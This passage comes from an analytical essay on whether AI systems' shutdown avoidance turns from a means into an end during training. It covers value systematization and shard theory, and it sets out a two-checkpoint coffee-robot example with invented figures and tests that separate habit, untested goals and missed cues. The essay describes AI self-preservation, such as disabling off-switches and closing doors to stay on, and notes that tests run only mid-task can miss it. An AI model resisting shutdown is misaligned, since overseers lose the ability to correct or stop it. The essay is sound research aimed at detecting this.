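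Ngo's writing is compatible with this. *Value systematization* defines values as concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, and strategies as ways of achieving goals, which agents typically discard when they are no longer useful. Ngo doubts that motivations divide cleanly into these two categories, and uses "goals" for the fuzzy area between them. Yet he describes how training might change which goals are terminal and which are instrumental. His argument counts against a sharp distinction between values and strategies, but it doesn't show that all goals respond the same way when they stop being useful.

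### Values that depend on the situation

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, offers a different reason to doubt the first premise. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the theory holds that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. Suppose a person tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward signal in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship shard" that affects their choices when friends are around.

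In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope described reward as the chisel that shapes an agent's values, not as the thing it values. He said that what a person sees or how they are currently thinking can activate a shard. This would explain why people on a diet hide biscuits from themselves, since the sight of a biscuit could activate a shard that would otherwise stay inactive. Hiding the packet would make little sense if they simply had one fixed value for fitness and another for biscuits.

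*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the idea to both people and artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning. The maze network that sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner seems to fit the idea quite well.

A coffee robot might have a shard that activates when someone reaches for its switch and favours plans for staying on. The shard would be more flexible than the habit of stepping back, because the robot could also close a door. But the robot might do nothing about a shutdown planned for next week, because nothing in front of it would activate the shard.

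The shard also need not refer to coffee, even if rewards for delivering coffee produced it. In that case, survival helped earn reward in training, but the robot never pursued survival as a means to coffee, so the second premise of the conversion claim would be false. The robot might keep resisting shutdown after the coffee arrived, even though nothing had been converted.

Shard theory is still too imprecise to determine what a particular network contains. When asked whether the same shard both suggests plans and judges them, Pope said there was no evidence favoring one answer over another. Part of his case for applying the theory to networks is that their activations resemble brain activity. For example, researchers can use a language model's activations to predict recordings from the brain's language areas for the same text. This is evidence of similar representations, but it is little help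 in determining whether either system separates means from ends.

### Would reflection sort out an agent's values?

Even if training first produces a jumble of situation-dependent values, an agent that can examine itself might put them in order. *Value Formation* sets out this view in a simplified model.

1. Training gives an agent many heuristics, each of which recommends actions in certain situations.
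2. The environment is too complex for fixed heuristics, so training also develops a general-purpose search, which takes a target and finds actions that would reach it.
3. The search can't directly read the knowledge built into the heuristics. The agent therefore studies when each one becomes active and what it seems to aim at, partly by imagining other situations.
4. The agent combines these aims into a single objective and plans for that.

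The essay gives several reasons to expect the last step. An agent whose heuristics conflict will undo its own work. Checking a long list of rules before every action is slow. A unified objective can also guide the agent in situations that its old heuristics don't cover. The essay calls the end result a "wrapper-mind", a mind whose planning all serves one fixed objective. The first premise would be true of such an agent.

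Under Step 3, survival could become an end without ever having been a means. The essay points out that a routine for playing chess well refers only to chess, whatever reason the agent has for wanting to win. Similarly, a coffee robot's routine for avoiding hands might refer only to staying on, whatever reward produced it. If the robot studied the routine, it could conclude that staying on was one of its aims and add survival to its objective.

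An agent might reflect on "avoid ambushes" and "escape fights you can't win" and merge them into "avoid death". On further reflection, it might decide that avoiding death was itself only a rule of thumb for something broader. Survival would then have changed from an end into a means, which is the reverse of what the conversion claim describes.

Pope doubts that agents will end up with a single objective. He used to think that shards would make every trade that benefited them, which would produce something close to a single objective. He now thinks this would take too much computation, because the agent would have to predict which situations it will face and weigh every shard that each situation might activate. The number of possible situations is probably exponentially large.

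He also argues that we can find an objective for a network without learning anything about its values. Researchers can rewrite a neural network as a system that minimises an energy function and produces exactly the same outputs, but this function is no easier to interpret than the network's weights. An investigator looking for ends therefore has to find an objective defined over things like coffee and shutdown, not just any quantity that the network can be said to minimise.

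*Value Formation* and Pope's reply are both mainly theoretical. *Value Formation* assumes that training will follow the path it describes because each step would improve performance, but it reports no experiment in which this happened. Its argument is most plausible for agents that can reason about their own motives and act on the result. A coffee robot with frozen weights that only turns camera images into movements can't carry out steps 3 and 4. The first premise is therefore reasonable for some networks, false for others, and may be only partly true for many.

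### From means to end during training

The second premise, that survival starts out as a means, has some support in language models. Gemini complied once its task was finished, which fits the premise, though obedience could also explain this. Google DeepMind tested a model that was already trained, so the result doesn't show what role survival played earlier in training. In other networks, shutdown avoidance might begin as a simple reaction, before the network learns to plan. The Sokoban network, for example, took time during training to develop its plans.

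The third premise could be made true by a process Ngo calls value concretization, in which a narrower value replaces a broader one. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and developers then train it in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns as much reward there as valuing resources. If the narrower value is also simpler for the network to represent, the broader one may disappear.

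Self-preservation could undergo a similar change, but it would not replace the task. A coffee robot that only stayed on would never deliver coffee, so training would not favour "stay on" over "deliver coffee". But if staying on is useful in every training situation, "stay on when it helps" and "stay on" produce the same behaviour during training. The second rule is simpler, and the reward does not penalise it.

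Pope mentions that signs of reward may also become rewarding themselves. A dog trainer who makes a sound before every treat can eventually use the sound as a reward. Staying on might gain value this way in an agent with a learned value function. Developers could also cause the change by mistakenly rewarding a means, since even a small reward can make it best to pursue the means forever.

Other features of training make conversion less likely. If training includes finished tasks in which resisting shutdown reduces reward, the simpler rule will earn less than the conditional one. Ngo also expects a network's values to change slowly by default, because each training step changes the weights only slightly. The third premise is possible, but no experiment has yet shown survival changing from an instrumental goal to a terminal one in a trained network.

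The fourth premise, that someone could detect the move, depends on what they examine. Ngo discusses the opposite change, in which an AI first values cooperating with people for its own sake and later cooperates only to put itself in a better position. He notes that the network's representation of cooperative behaviour might hardly change. The conversion of survival into a terminal goal could be equally hard to detect. A probe that read "about to shut down" from the network might work just as well before and after, and the robot's behaviour might also stay the same as long as it had a task. The difference would appear only if an experimenter made survival useless for the task.

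### The conversion claim without a hierarchy

We can keep what is testable in the conversion claim without assuming that a network sorts its goals into means and ends:

*Between two checkpoints, a network's shutdown avoidance comes to depend less on whether survival serves any tested goal, while the network stays flexible in how it avoids shutdown.*

The experimenter can measure this dependence as

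*D* = *P*(avoids shutdown | survival serves the goal) − *P*(avoids shutdown | survival doesn't serve it).

*P* is the share of runs in which the network avoids shutdown. *D* is large if the network avoids shutdown only for the sake of the goal, and zero if it does so equally often either way. The measure applies to a network made of shards as easily as to a planner, because it doesn't refer to a stored objective or to the weight on survival, *s*.

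The restated claim fits Ngo's way of describing goals. A fall in *D* means that the task affects shutdown avoidance less than before, which can happen by degrees. The requirement that the network stay flexible is meant to exclude habits. The word "tested" is needed because an experimenter can only fulfil or remove goals that they have thought of.

The new claim is weaker than the old one because it doesn't require survival to have become an end. It also applies to more networks, since *D* could fall in one that never represented survival as a means to anything.

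### An example with two checkpoints

Suppose developers save two checkpoints of the coffee robot, A and B, with further training between them. They test each one when it has coffee to deliver, and again when the coffee has already arrived and it has nothing left to do. The figures are invented.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shutdown when the task needs it running | 80% | 82% |
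| Avoids shutdown when the task is void | 5% | 60% |
| Dependence on the task, *D* | 75 points | 22 points |

Developers who tested the robot only while it was working would see a rise from 80 to 82 per cent. With 200 independent runs for each figure, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The 53-point fall in *D*, with a standard error of about 5.5 points, is far too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

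Including a few finished tasks in an ordinary test wouldn't help much if the developers looked only at the overall resistance rate. If the task were void in one run out of ten, that rate would be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 72.5 per cent for A and 79.8 per cent for B. The developers might notice the modest increase, but they wouldn't know that about three-quarters of it came from runs in which the robot had nothing left to do.

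They should report all four rates and not just *D*. If further training had made the robot resist more in every situation, the rate with a live task might have reached 100 per cent while the other rate kept rising. *D* would then shrink partly because the higher rate couldn't rise any further. That isn't the problem in this example, where the rate with a live task is still 18 points below 100 per cent.

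### Other explanations for the fall

The fall from 75 to 22 points satisfies only the first half of the restated claim. Checkpoint B might be acting out of habit, protecting a goal that nobody tested, or failing to detect that the task is void. Each explanation needs a different test.

| Explanation | Further test, with the task void | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Make the familiar way of resisting fail, and offer an unfamiliar one that the robot is able to use | B uses the unfamiliar way |
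| An untested goal | Fulfil or remove the suspected goal at the same time as the task | B still resists |
| B doesn't notice that the task is void | Check whether B stops other work that only the task requires | B stops the other work but still resists |

The last explanation is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose B would behave like A whenever it noticed the coffee on the desk, resisting 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise resists as if the task were live. If it fails to notice in a fraction *f* of the runs, then

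0.82*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*) = 0.60,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.71. B would have to overlook the coffee in about 71 per cent of runs. The developers could check whether it still grinds beans or walks to the coffee machine. If it stops doing so in 95 per cent of runs, the remaining runs can account for at most 5 of the 60 points.

To test for habit, the developers could use the plug and the door described earlier, after checking that B closes the door when it has coffee to deliver. Suppose it does so in 70 per cent of runs with a live task but only 5 per cent when the task is void. This suggests that most of B's resistance after the coffee arrives is habit, because B can use the new method but rarely does so without coffee to deliver. If it still closed the door in 50 per cent of runs with the task void, habit would be a poor explanation.

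An untested goal is harder to rule out. For instance, training between the checkpoints may have taught B to deliver the post. If B's resistance fell from 60 to 8 per cent once both the coffee and the post had arrived, that goal would explain most of the resistance. If it stayed near 60 per cent, the developers could rule out that goal, but not every other one. They should also run the same test on A, since they are trying to explain a difference between A and B.

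The tests need to be combined in the same runs, because B might close the door only when it hasn't noticed the coffee, or only because it still has post to deliver. The best evidence for the restated claim would be runs in which B had stopped all work on the coffee, had no post left and still found an unfamiliar way to stay switched on, while A did not.

### Which systems the question suits

The answer is clearest for a planner with a stored objective, because an investigator can run the behavioural tests and also check whether the objective itself scores survival. The two results might still disagree for the short-sighted planner described earlier, which relies on stored estimates.

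Goal-conditioned policies, which receive their goal as an input, are almost as suitable. The experimenter can keep the weights fixed and give the network a goal that survival helps it achieve, then one where survival doesn't help. For a robot that fetches drinks, the second might be to fetch a drink that is already on the desk. The result is reliable only if the robot can interpret both goals, because a goal code that wasn't in its training might disrupt its behavior instead of changing what it pursues.

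A reactive policy has no means or ends involving survival, so the original question has no good answer for it. Its *D* can still change between checkpoints. The test with the plug and the door will usually show that a habit has spread to more situations. But a reactive network with very varied training might respond well to an unfamiliar threat. The restated claim could then be true of it, although survival would not be an end by the mechanistic definition.

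Language models are easy to test, but the results are hard to generalize. Wording and role-play can affect a result, so it applies only to the kinds of prompt the experimenter used. Untested goals in the weights may affect it too. If the prompt includes a shutdown instruction, B might resist more than A just because it has become less obedient, so some runs should omit the instruction and leave the choice open.

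Within these limits, developers could answer the restated question for a language model now, because they have access to checkpoints. The study of o3's beliefs about its grader has already compared two checkpoints on a different question. Palisade's and Google DeepMind's shutdown tests used finished models, so they can show how much resistance depends on the task but not how that dependence changed during training.

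### Does only behaviour matter for safety?

Someone worried about safety might say that the distinction doesn't matter, because a robot that disables its off-switch is dangerous whether it does so to fetch the coffee or to preserve itself. The commenter on Google DeepMind's results made a similar point about language models.

The objection is right about a robot in the middle of its task. If 1,000 operators tried to switch off each checkpoint while it was fetching coffee, A would resist about 800 of them and B about 820. If they waited until the coffee had arrived, A would resist about 50 and B about 600. The checkpoints' behaviour differs mainly after the task is done, which a test of working robots leaves out.

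So the distinction matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because it helps predict which precautions will work. Operators can reduce checkpoint A's resistance by letting it finish its errand, or by giving the errand to a second robot that A predicts will complete it. These steps leave most of B's resistance in place. A new kind of switch might be enough if that resistance is habit, but B might find a way around it if it searches for new ways to stay on.

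The two kinds of self-preservation could also lead to different side effects. A robot that protects itself only so that it can get the coffee has a reason not to block the door with the coffee machine or damage anything else it needs for the errand, while a robot that cares only about survival does not. But neither robot has a reason to spare things that don't matter to its goal.

If two networks behaved identically in every possible situation, the distinction between terminal and instrumental self-preservation would make no difference to safety. It would also make little practical difference for an agent whose tasks never end. A robot that always has another cup to deliver may never lose its instrumental reason to survive, so its operators can't rely on waiting for that to happen. They would have to hand over its work, remove its goal or keep an off switch it can't interfere with.
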